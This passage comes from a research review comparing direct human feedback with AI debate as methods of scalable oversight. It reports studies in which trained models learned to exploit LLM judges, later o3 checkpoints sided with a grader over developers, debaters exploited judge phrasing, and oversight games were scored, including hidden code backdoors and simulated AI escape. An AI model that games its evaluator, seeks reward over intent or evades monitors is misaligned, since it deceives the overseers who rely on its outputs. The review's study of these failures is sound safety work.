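This result complicates the idea of a model outgrowing its evaluator. The model had 8 billion parameters and the judge 120 billion, so the model was almost certainly the less capable of the two. It had become very persuasive to that kind of judge without getting better at anything else. The single model in Google DeepMind's 2026 training study also learned to exploit a judge, which suggests the problem isn't limited to one set-up. Testing the judges beforehand did little to predict how training would turn out. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold standard slightly more closely than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect). Yet models trained against the two judges ended up with very different gold-standard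 scores, and none of them did the tasks well.

The researchers recognised the deception here as soon as they read the answers, which gives people one advantage. The wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' study were more dangerous in that respect because people read them and still believed them.

A model may also come to seek the grader's approval as a general strategy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks its grader's approval will behave identically to one that tries to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

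They tested whether the model follows its developers or the grader by changing what it believed each of them wanted. One copy of the model trained on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then received a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The first copy should keep the promise more often than the second if the model follows its developers, and less often if the model follows the grader.

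| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On tests of harmless coding style choices, the later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users and developers. The effect varied between tasks, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding environments they tested. The grader in their documents was also automatic, so the results don't directly show how a model would treat human raters.

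They do suggest a way the failure could speed up. The models in the 2022 experiments found a reward model's errors by trial and error. A model that represents its grader, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards, could look for those errors deliberately. The 9 per cent figure is also somewhat reassuring, because the late version was very honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. But that honesty would then depend on a judge who could recognise it.

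### Where people can still check

How far models have outgrown people depends heavily on the kind of work. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

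These comparisons have limits. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times are for someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, and that most of the tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Models are weaker where the work calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations they reviewed useful. So people still seem able to give informative feedback on some of the work that is hardest to grade automatically, although Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on such tasks too.

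Someone who is worse than a model at a task can still judge it well, as with the simulated robot's backflip. Tests can check a program that took 27 hours of skilled work. Where a reliable check exists, direct feedback can work well even when the model is much more skilled than the evaluator, and developers may not need human ratings at all. Wen and colleagues' models, trained on true correctness, are a small example.

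Direct feedback works worst when the work exceeds the evaluator's skill and nothing else can check it easily. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study had ten minutes, which would be about 0.6 per cent of a 27-hour task. That may be enough if the evaluator knows which part to look at, but a model that presents only its own answer has no incentive to point out the part that is wrong.

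## What do the theoretical arguments predict?

In a debate, a second model earns its reward by pointing out errors in the first model's answer. Theorists' predictions of how much this helps depend heavily on what they assume about the judge and the debaters.

### What a limited judge can check

The best-known argument comes from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They gave the models unlimited computing power, so that only the judge's was limited, and asked which problems each form of supervision could settle.

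A judge working alone can settle problems in the class P, which an efficient algorithm can solve. If a model supplies an answer with evidence and the judge only checks it, the judge can also settle problems in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. For example, it may take a long time to seat 200 wedding guests so that nobody shares a table with an enemy, but anyone can check a finished plan table by table. Irving and colleagues compared the case where the judge checks a model's answer to reinforcement learning from a judge's ratings, so it is the closest their theory comes to direct feedback.

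PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if solving them would take an astronomically long time. It includes everything in NP and, complexity theorists believe, much harder problems. One example is working out who would win a turn-limited game of Go if both sides played perfectly. There seems to be no short proof of who wins, because a winning strategy needs an answer to every possible reply at every turn. But two very strong players can play the game out in front of a novice, who only has to check the rules and count the score.

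Debate has the same structure. Let H(q, x, y) = 1 if the judge decides that Alice wins on question q after she states x and Bob replies y. Alice has a winning strategy if, for some x and every y, H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further statement adds another "for some" or "for every". Irving and colleagues showed that optimal debate can settle any problem in PSPACE if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question.

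The comparison slightly overstates debate's advantage. According to a theorem Adi Shamir published in 1990, a single model can also convince an efficient judge of anything in PSPACE, as long as the judge can ask it random questions over many rounds. But that method requires turning the whole question into algebra, which isn't possible when part of the answer depends on a person's judgement.

### Halving a dispute

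A long calculation shows where the extra reach comes from. Suppose it has 1,048,576 steps, which is 2 to the power of 20, and Alice gives the wrong final result. The judge can check any single step, but checking all of them at one a minute would take two years without a break. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice states the final result and the intermediate result at the halfway point.
2. Bob says which half contains an error.
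3. Alice states the intermediate result in the middle of that half, Bob picks a half again, and so on.

After 20 rounds they disagree about one step, which the judge checks. Alice cannot avoid being caught, because a wrong final result requires a wrong step somewhere. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one round, so a billion steps would take about 30.

This works if both sides play optimally, the honest side can find the flaw and the judge is right about the last step. Real debaters and judges will fall short of that, and an invented example shows how much it matters. Suppose one step is wrong, and a judge giving direct feedback sees every step written out but has time to check only 1,024 of them, chosen at random. In the debate, Bob picks the half containing the wrong step 99 per cent of the time in each round, and the judge makes no mistakes.

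| Steps in the calculation | Chance that direct feedback finds the flaw | Chance that debate finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 100% | 90% |
| 2,048 | 50% | 90% |
| 16,384 | 6% | 87% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 82% |

Direct feedback does better than debate on the shortest calculation, because the judge can check everything and debate adds the risk that Bob makes a mistake. Direct feedback does far worse once the calculation doubles in length. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a similar trade-off when a person reviews a single model's claim. Each extra check helps to catch false claims but gives a true one another chance to fail.

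Debate's advantage also depends on Bob being very reliable. If Bob picked the correct half only 70 per cent of the time, the chance of finding the flaw in the longest calculation would drop to 0.08 per cent, slightly worse than checking steps at random.

The judge's task may also be harder than it sounds. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their dispute to one inference, and the judge has to decide whether it follows without knowing what most of the words mean. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether people can do this. Many real questions also require weighing several kinds of evidence, while a debate follows a single line of argument. One debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary, but Irving and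 colleagues weren't sure this would work in general. They described the complexity results as analogies, not as forecasts of what trained models would achieve.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

In 2020 Beth Barnes questioned whether the honest debater could always find the flaw, describing what is called the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an argument into so many pieces that the honest debater can tell the conclusion is wrong but not which piece contains the error.

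Suppose Alice claims in a debate that a 600-digit number is prime. She divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor, and finding one can be far harder. He has to guess which range to challenge and will probably guess wrong. Alice may not know where the factor is either. In this case Bob could show the judge the test, but on many questions experts have difficulty explaining briefly why they disbelieve a claim.

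The judge can't solve the problem by siding with Bob whenever he says there must be a flaw somewhere. Bob could say the same about any long argument, so honest debaters with long, correct arguments would lose too.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) dealt with part of this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In the original theory, an honest debater might need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the question. They designed protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many. For a question of size 50, for example, 50 cubed is 125,000 steps, while 2 to the power of 50 is more than a quadrillion.

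Their protocols also work for systems that behave randomly, which the halving method can't handle. For example, if a calculation involves coin tosses, Alice could report 20 heads in a row. Bob can't show that any single toss is impossible, even though the whole sequence has only about a one-in-a-million chance.

Doubly-efficient debate helps when the honest side has a feasible way of working out the answer. It doesn't fully solve the obfuscated-arguments problem, because a dishonest debater can still split a question into smaller ones that the honest side can't answer. In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate to deal with that. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, set out how it works:

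1. The prover makes a claim and breaks it into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks the subclaim on which the estimator seems most mistaken, and the process repeats until it reaches something simple enough to check.

The estimator can therefore doubt an argument without locating the flaw. Suppose one of a thousand subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 99.9 per cent probability of being true. Each estimate is reasonable, so the prover has little to gain by challenging any of them. But if the subclaims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 37 per cent, so the judge has good reason not to accept the conclusion.

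An honest prover would face the same estimates and the same doubt if all thousand subclaims were true but the estimator couldn't tell. The theory therefore assumes that arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not drastically change the verdict on the main claim. An argument is not stable if it needs every step in a long chain to hold, but it is more likely to be stable if it has several independent lines of support.

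### Can models learn to play the game?

Guan and Hou, in a paper for a 2026 AAAI symposium, trained language models on the full prover-estimator protocol. Both roles started from a version of Llama with only 1 billion parameters. The models debated answers to questions about passages, often several thousand words long, and stronger models decided whether the final subclaims were true. Training rewarded the estimator for accurate probabilities, using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the estimate and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better, and an estimator that always estimates 50 per cent scores 0.25. Reinforcement learning rewarded the prover partly for how well it exposed the estimator's mistakes.

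Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. The prover's rewards were mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the starting model's. Guan and Hou also tried models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, with similar results. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training.

Guan and Hou conclude that even if a game rewards honesty when both sides play perfectly, training can fail to produce honesty because the models may never learn to play that way. They consider this a structural problem, not just one of scale. Their evidence for that is thin. In the sample debate they published, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's answers stayed near 50 per cent even though it had the passage. Results from models that can barely play the game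 are weak evidence of how its incentives would affect models that can play it well. The debates were also short, and Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation. They say their results don't refute the theory.

The experiment is still useful because it tests something that the proofs take for granted. Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on a debate-trained AI to do research inside the company:

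- The model has become good at the debate game.
- Being good at the game means that the model is mostly honest.
- It will not become much less honest once in use.
- Its work can tolerate some errors.

The complexity arguments apply mainly to the second of these, while Guan and Hou's models failed at the first. Even with capable models, training might not converge on honesty. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

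### Errors that a debater can aim for

An honest and capable debater can still lose if the judge gets the last step wrong. How often this happens depends on whether the judge's errors are random. Suppose a judge gets 1 step in 100 wrong. If the errors are random, a liar who ends up defending a false step wins about 1 per cent of the time. If the judge always gets the same kinds of step wrong, a calculation of a million steps would contain about 10,000 of them, and a liar who knew which they were could put the false result at one of them and win every time.

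In a 2026 paper on this problem, known as judge hacking, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk, according to a summary by Carro and colleagues. Diversity matters because a majority vote can correct one judge's error only if most of the others don't share it. If three judges each make independent errors 10 per cent of the time, a majority of them will be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time.

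Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of jury. Weighting people's votes by their confidence gave the best results, with accuracy rising from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. None of the model juries improved significantly. When the same model filled every seat and most of the jurors started with the same mistaken belief, a majority vote preserved the mistake, and adding more jurors didn't help. These results are weak evidence of how juries would fare against a determined liar, because the debaters argued for fixed statements and could not choose claims that the jury would misjudge.

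Cognitive biases are one likely source of systematic errors in human judges. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by what one already believes rather than by its logic. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that such biases undermine debate. It uses debates that fixed each side's facts and conclusion in advance and varied the reasoning between them. Model judges have weaknesses too. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, the critic easily swayed a weakened judge.

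Systematic errors also damage direct feedback, so they aren't necessarily a reason to prefer it to debate. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to warn the judge, but the warning doesn't help if the same blind spot stops the judge from recognising that it is correct.

### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels and colleagues took a more empirical approach. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, usually the weaker model, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. Each model received one Elo rating as Guard and another as Houdini. They compared these ratings with the model's Chatbot Arena rating, which they used as a rough measure of general capability.

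They expected skill at a game to depend on general capability in three stages. Below some level g₁, a model can't really play, so skill stays flat. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, it rises in a straight line:

skill = E₁ + α(g − g₁),

where g is general capability, E₁ is the skill of a model that can't play and α is how much skill each extra point of capability brings. Above g₂ skill is flat again, because there is nothing left to learn. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are. The pattern fitted a simple counting game well. For the oversight games they used simpler versions of the curve where the data didn't show every stage.

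Debate gave encouraging results on a set of questions about common misconceptions, where judges improved with general capability while debaters' ratings stayed flat. Engels and colleagues expected debaters' ratings to stay flat because a stronger model on one side of a debate faces an equally strong one on the other. On their fitted curves, a judge's chance of success therefore depends little on how capable the debaters are and much more on the judge's own ability. Results on two other sets of questions were similar, but on a fourth neither judges nor debaters improved much. In a different game, where the attacker (the "Houdini") hides a flaw in a computer program, attackers gained more from general capability than defenders did.

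They then asked whether a chain of overseers could do better than one. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller steps make each link more likely to hold, but the chain fails if any link does. Suppose that each side's skill at the game rises point for point with its general capability, and that the game gives the Guard a 300-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini. If the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, a single step leaves the Guard 100 points behind, with a 36 per cent chance of success. Two steps of 200 points leave it 100 points ahead each time, with a 64 per cent chance at each step and 41 per cent overall. Four steps lower the overall chance to 33 per cent, because more links can fail.

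With the best number of steps for each game, they estimated these success rates at a gap of 400 points:

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

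Debate had by far the highest success rate, at 51.7 per cent, but a judge who tossed a coin would win half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. Estimated success generally fell in every game as the gap grew beyond 400 points, with debate settling at about 50 per cent. A training signal that close to chance would carry very little information about which answers are right.

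These figures extrapolate the fitted lines, assuming that skill never levels off, and the models behaved deceptively only because they were prompted to. Engels and colleagues did not include direct feedback among their games, though they name RLHF for future testing, so their results can't show which protocol would rank first at any gap.

### When both debaters know the same things

*Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) compares debate with RLAIF, a single-model method. In Young's theory, the value of debate depends on the difference in knowledge between the two debaters, not on the gap between them and the judge.

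Young treats each model's knowledge as a set of directions in an abstract space, and the judge's standard as one preferred direction. A model scores well if its knowledge covers much of that direction. Let K be the best score that the better of the two models can reach alone, and let η measure how much relevant knowledge the other model adds. Debate can combine what both know, so its advantage is

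Δ = √(K² + η²) − K.

Here is the advantage when K is 0.6:

| Knowledge the other model adds (η) | Advantage of debate (Δ) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 0.003 |
| 0.12 | 0.012 |
| 0.60 | 0.249 |
| 0.80 | 0.400 |

If the models know exactly the same things, debate has no advantage. When their knowledge differs slightly, doubling the difference roughly quadruples the advantage, but the advantage remains tiny and probably doesn't justify running a second model. When their knowledge differs a lot, the advantage grows almost in proportion to the difference.

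Young also shows that competition can keep models from cooperating. Suppose the best answer would score 0.9 but requires knowledge from both models, and the best they can do without cooperating is 0.6. Each model also earns a bonus for arguing its own side forcefully. If the bonus is below 0.3, they share what they know. Above 0.3, both argue for their own side and the score stays at 0.6.

The theory assumes that the judge scores every answer perfectly, which removes the problem that debate was meant to solve. A critic that knows nothing new can't help a perfect judge, but an imperfect one may still need someone to point out the wrong step, even if both debaters know where it is. In OpenAI's test with handwritten digits, debate made the judge much more accurate even though both debaters saw the same image. Young's claim that the complexity results matter in practice only when the debaters'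 knowledge differs therefore seems too strong.

The theory is more persuasive as a warning about shared ignorance. Young cites a 2025 finding by Shashwat Goel and colleagues that leading models' errors become more alike as the models improve. A critic that shares the other model's mistakes can't expose them, however good the judge is.

### Predictions for small, large and very large gaps

In the table below, the gap is small if the judge can check a whole answer, large if the judge can check only parts of it, and very large if the judge may be unable to check even the last disputed step.

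| Argument | Small gap | Large gap | Very large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP and PSPACE | Level | Debate ahead | No guarantee, because the judge may get the last step wrong |
| Obfuscated arguments | Little effect | Debate's lead shrinks where flaws are hard to locate | The lead may disappear |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Level | Debate ahead if the honest side can feasibly work out the answer | No guarantee without correct human judgements |
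| Prover-estimator debate | Level | Debate ahead if arguments are stable and training succeeds | No guarantee if the final subclaims are too hard to check |
| Systematic judge errors | Little effect if the judge can recognise the errors | Either protocol may suffer | Debate may fail as badly as direct feedback |
| Oversight games | No ranking | No ranking, with debate close to chance at 400 points | No ranking, with debate at about 50% |
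| Differences in debaters' knowledge | Level if the debaters know the same things | Debate ahead only if their knowledge differs | The same, but only with a perfect judge |

None of these arguments alone implies that direct feedback does better than debate when the capability gap between model and evaluator is small. That happens only if debate introduces errors that a judge working directly would avoid, as it did in the 1,024-step calculation, where Bob occasionally made mistakes.

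## Do stronger debaters make a weak judge more accurate?

Irving and colleagues' case for debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, improving both debaters equally should help the honest one more, and the judge should become more accurate without getting better at judging. Researchers can test this without perfect debaters by comparing weaker debaters with stronger ones. Akbir Khan and colleagues did so in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and several later experiments copied their design.

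### A story the judge cannot read

Khan and colleagues used a task similar to the one in Michael and colleagues' 2023 experiment, but models did all the arguing. The questions were about science fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset. They kept only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly but that fewer than half of readers had got right when given 45 seconds. Each question came with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, typically about 5,000 words long, but the judge could not.

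Each debate lasted three rounds. In each round, the two debaters wrote at the same time, having seen each other's arguments from earlier rounds. Each debater could write up to 150 words per round, and a consultant arguing alone for an assigned answer could write up to 300, so the judge read at most 900 words under either protocol. The limits were needed because model judges preferred longer arguments, even when they were worse.

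A program checked each quotation against the story and marked exact matches as verified, to expose invented evidence. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations. With an early version of the instructions, the model judge believed unverified quotations just as readily, so the researchers had to state the rule explicitly.

Two methods strengthened the arguers without retraining a model or knowing the right answer. In best-of-N, a model wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, and GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, picked the one most likely to persuade a judge who hadn't read the story. In critique-and-refinement, a critic that had read the story suggested improvements, and the debater rewrote its argument to follow the most helpful suggestion. Best-of-N worked better, although GPT-4-Turbo's gains levelled off after 16 versions.

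With the most persuasive arguers, the judges scored as follows:

| Judge | No arguments | Assigned consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5 per cent, so debate recovered about 60 per cent of the accuracy the judge lost by not reading it.

The human scores for debate and consultancy come from 21 people, who made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The 60 per cent comes from a separate set of questions, so comparing it with these scores is less exact. Debate's lead over consultancy was clear when people read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and only just significant when they could question the arguers (p = 0.048). People also had a fair idea of when they might be wrong, while the model judges were overconfident. When people judged finished debates, they were at least 75 per cent confident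 on 65 per cent of the questions, and they got 94 per cent of those right.

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind every human mistake. In 74 per cent of the failed consultancies, the judge had been unable to get key evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and receives none can't tell whether there is none or the consultant is hiding it. In a debate, the opponent has read the story and has an incentive to produce the evidence. Debates failed most often because the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, so better debaters might help.

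### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness by holding a tournament among 20 debaters, which they made from four language models with different amounts of optimisation. They paired debaters with similar records, which took 40 matches instead of the 190 needed for every pair to meet. In each match, both debaters argued both sides of 291 questions, so neither gained from having the easier answers.

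The researchers calculated an overall Elo rating for each debater and separate ratings for arguing the right and wrong answers. When two copies of the same model debate each other, the usual Elo formula predicts the judge's accuracy from the difference between the model's right-answer and wrong-answer ratings.

The judge's accuracy therefore depends on how much better the model is at arguing for the truth than against it. An advantage of 200 points gives an accuracy of 76 per cent. A model that improved equally at both would win more debates against other models but would not make the judge more accurate.

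Debaters with higher overall ratings also had a larger advantage when arguing for the right answer. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, and the judge's accuracy rose with the debater's overall rating. The same trend appeared with two other model judges, even though best-of-N had selected arguments to suit GPT-4-Turbo.

More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made the judge less accurate, because best-of-N improved their arguments for wrong answers more than those for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already taught the models to argue well for right answers, which left more room for improvement on the wrong ones. Sampling more versions of an argument also gave a consultant more chances to find a deceptive one.

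Part of the decline is simple arithmetic. An assigned consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so a consultant who always wins leaves the judge at exactly 50 per cent. If the consultant wins a share w of all cases, and w is at least a half, the judge's accuracy can't exceed 1.5 − w:

| Cases the consultant wins | Highest possible judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 80% |
| 90% | 60% |
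| 100% | 50% |

According to Michael's talk, the model judge in this study believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time, so its accuracy could not exceed about 60 per cent, however informative the arguments were. Debate has no such limit, because the judge always rejects one of the two sides. A less trusting judge's accuracy with a consultant might not have fallen at all, so this objection bears directly on half of the central result.

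A more skilled consultant doesn't always make a judge less accurate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had models judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Their accuracy fell sharply when a lone consultant argued for the wrong verdict and was steadier in debate, which fits the earlier findings. But GPT-4o, one of the judges, was more accurate with a stronger consultant than with a weaker one.

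### Did the curves cross?

As the arguers became more persuasive, the gap in judge accuracy between the two protocols widened. Khan and colleagues report no point at which the two accuracy curves crossed. The judge lacked access to the same story throughout, so only the arguers' persuasiveness varied.

Arguers with nothing useful to say would leave the judge with roughly its unaided accuracy under either protocol, so the two trends should end up close together as arguers get weaker. The trends therefore can't stay straight indefinitely, though if they did, they would cross and consultancy would lead for all weaker arguers. Consultancy could still lead for arguers of intermediate strength, if they argued well for right answers and badly for wrong ones. The GPT-4 consultants in Michael and colleagues' study argued badly for wrong answers, and people did about as well with them as with GPT-4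 debaters.

However, in Khan and colleagues' first trial with human judges, debate beat consultancy even though the GPT-4 arguers were not optimised. Fleming's small replication, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, also found debate effective without optimisation. A crossover among weak arguers is possible, but these experiments don't establish one.

The evidence that people benefit from stronger debaters is thinner than the evidence for model judges. Khan and colleagues tested people with two lower-rated debaters, and they were less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo:

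| Debater | Elo rating from model judges | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | 141 | Highest |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 | 79 | Lower |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | −60 | About the same as with Claude 2.1 |

The two weaker debaters were 139 points apart, yet people did about equally well with both, so ratings from model judges apparently don't fully predict what persuades people. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) also call the direction of the trend ambiguous for the strongest debaters, those at GPT-4's level.

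### Quotations and reluctant liars

Much of the benefit seems to come from the verified quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed them, the judge became less accurate, and when they kept the quotations but removed the debaters' arguments, the judge did better than with both. The arguments therefore helped the dishonest side on balance, which is a problem for the view that debate works because honest debaters expose their opponents' bad reasoning.

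The judge also depends on the program that checks quotes. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) gives an example from an earlier experiment with the same dataset. The question is where a character called Dan took his companion in a flying machine. The wrong answer is a time machine factory, and the debater defending it had a verified passage in which Dan finds a company called "Time, Incorporated" in a directory. The right answer is a prison, and the other debater quoted the decisive passage, in which Dan says "This is where they do time". The program marked that passage as unverified, so a judge who followed the rules would have ignored it.

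Without a checking program, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Khan and colleagues accept that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge evidence it can trust. They suggest that simulators or experimental data could provide such evidence in other fields, but a model's general knowledge may be hard to cite or verify.

The debaters may also have been unusually poor liars. Their training had encouraged honesty, and they sometimes conceded when assigned a wrong answer. These concessions make the judge look more accurate than it would be against a model that was willing to lie. Khan and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing prompts that won more debates rather than prompts that made the judge more accurate, since a debater that concedes will lose.

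*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that even a debater that never concedes may argue better for what it believes. Some of the advantage of arguing for the truth could then come from models usually believing the right answer, and that advantage might shrink or even reverse on questions where the model is mistaken. Khan and colleagues left open whether debate would work with deceptive models.

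### Training models to win

Best-of-32 is mild optimisation compared with training, which is how Irving and colleagues meant debate to be used.

Radhakrishnan used reinforcement learning to train debaters based on Anthropic's Claude 2. Earlier models had struggled to respond to an opponent, so each debater wrote only an opening statement, without seeing the other's. Each was rewarded according to how much the judge preferred its answer to the opponent's. The debaters became more persuasive with training, and generating several arguments and keeping the best made them more persuasive still.

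The judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent. But Radhakrishnan was also training the judge on the correct answers, which probably explains much of the gain. When he paired the same judge with debaters of different strengths, he saw no strong relationship between the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy. He thought the models might not be capable enough yet.

In early runs, the debaters learned to exploit an untrained judge. They began a case for the wrong answer by saying that the right one might seem correct at first glance, a phrase the judge favored. Training the judge alongside the debaters stopped this. So a competing argument doesn't necessarily prevent reward hacking, at least when the debaters can't reply to each other.

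Arnesen and colleagues had more success a year later. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate QuALITY questions over two rounds. The model wrote two versions of a speech, continued the debate from each, and learned to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in its side. They used a variant of direct preference optimisation, which learns from such comparisons and is simpler than the full reinforcement learning that Kenton and colleagues used in 2026.

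They also dealt with the judge's credulity. Before they trained their consultant, an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with it 72 per cent of the time. They fine-tuned the judge on people's verdicts from the two earlier studies, so that its stated confidence matched how often it was right. They didn't train it on arguments from their own debaters.

After training, the debater beat its earlier self 82.5 per cent of the time, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The accuracy gain is statistically significant but small for such a large improvement in debating. An 82.5 per cent win rate corresponds to a lead of about 270 Elo points, whereas raising accuracy from 75 to 79 per cent would need an extra advantage of only about 40 points for the side arguing for the correct answer. Most of the improvement must therefore have helped the model argue for right and wrong answers alike.

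Consultancy training raised the consultant's win rate from 36 to about 50 per cent but had no detectable effect on judge accuracy. Much of the decline in accuracy in the earlier study was therefore probably due to its trusting judge, whereas stronger debaters still improved accuracy with a better judge. But the new consultants were still much less persuasive than the old ones, and more training might have made them harmful to accuracy.

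Arnesen and colleagues also gave consultancy two better chances against debate. One was double consultancy, in which the judge reads both consultants' cases together. In the other, ensembled consultancy, the judge scores the two cases separately and the researchers average the results. These were the average accuracies over the whole of training:

| Protocol | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single assigned consultancy | 68% |
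| Ensembled consultancy | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Debate's lead over a single consultant falls from 9 points to 2 once the judge can read a case for each answer side by side. Refutation seems to have contributed little, since the judge was just as accurate after one round, when neither debater had yet seen the other's argument, as after two.

Debate may have mattered more during training. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had before training, while the consultants seemed to quote less and repeated themselves. GPT-4o, which had no part in training, ranked the successive versions of the debater almost exactly as the training judge did (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, so they had probably learned some tricks that worked mainly on the training judge. One-round debates allow a cleaner comparison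 with double consultancy, because the judge sees the same format in both and only the training differs. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with the debate-trained models, although the difference from the final consultant was not significant.

The study also partly addresses the concern about reluctant liars. Before the final stage of training, the debater would have chosen the right answer to 66 per cent of the questions. On the rest, where it preferred the wrong answer, the judge of a debate was still right 65.7 per cent of the time. Better debaters made the judge more accurate on both groups of questions. The right answer therefore had some advantage even when the model didn't prefer it. But the model was arguing for answers it had been assigned, not trying to deceive its overseers.

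In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) looked for better debating strategies without changing the model. They started with 35 written strategies, such as appealing to reason, authority or emotion. After each tournament they discarded the weaker half, and a model wrote variations on the rest. In one experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter model, a strategy's Elo rating correlated strongly with judge accuracy on questions held back for testing (r = 0.892).

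That figure rests on only ten questions, and the comparison included a family of deliberately inept strategies, which would strengthen the correlation even if the good strategies were indistinguishable. In another run, strategies based on deception overtook those based on reason in the last two of 20 generations. Even so, strategies selected for winning did at least as well on new questions as strategies selected for helping the judge find the right answer, so selecting for persuasion didn't noticeably reduce accuracy, at least under this amount of selection pressure.

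All three of these later experiments still hid the story from the judge, and the first two also used verified quotations, so they show little about a judge who has all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning. Khan and colleagues had tried debate without a hidden text before settling on QuALITY. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate did worse on nine of ten benchmarks than the best way of asking the model directly. When the weaker Claude 2 judged GPT-4 debaters, it did no better than when it answered on its own. Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 couldn't reason well enough about what it was reading. Across nine tasks, Kenton and colleagues (2024) also found that debaters' skill was less closely related to judge accuracy outside reading comprehension.

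## Does debate help when the judge lacks skill and not just information?

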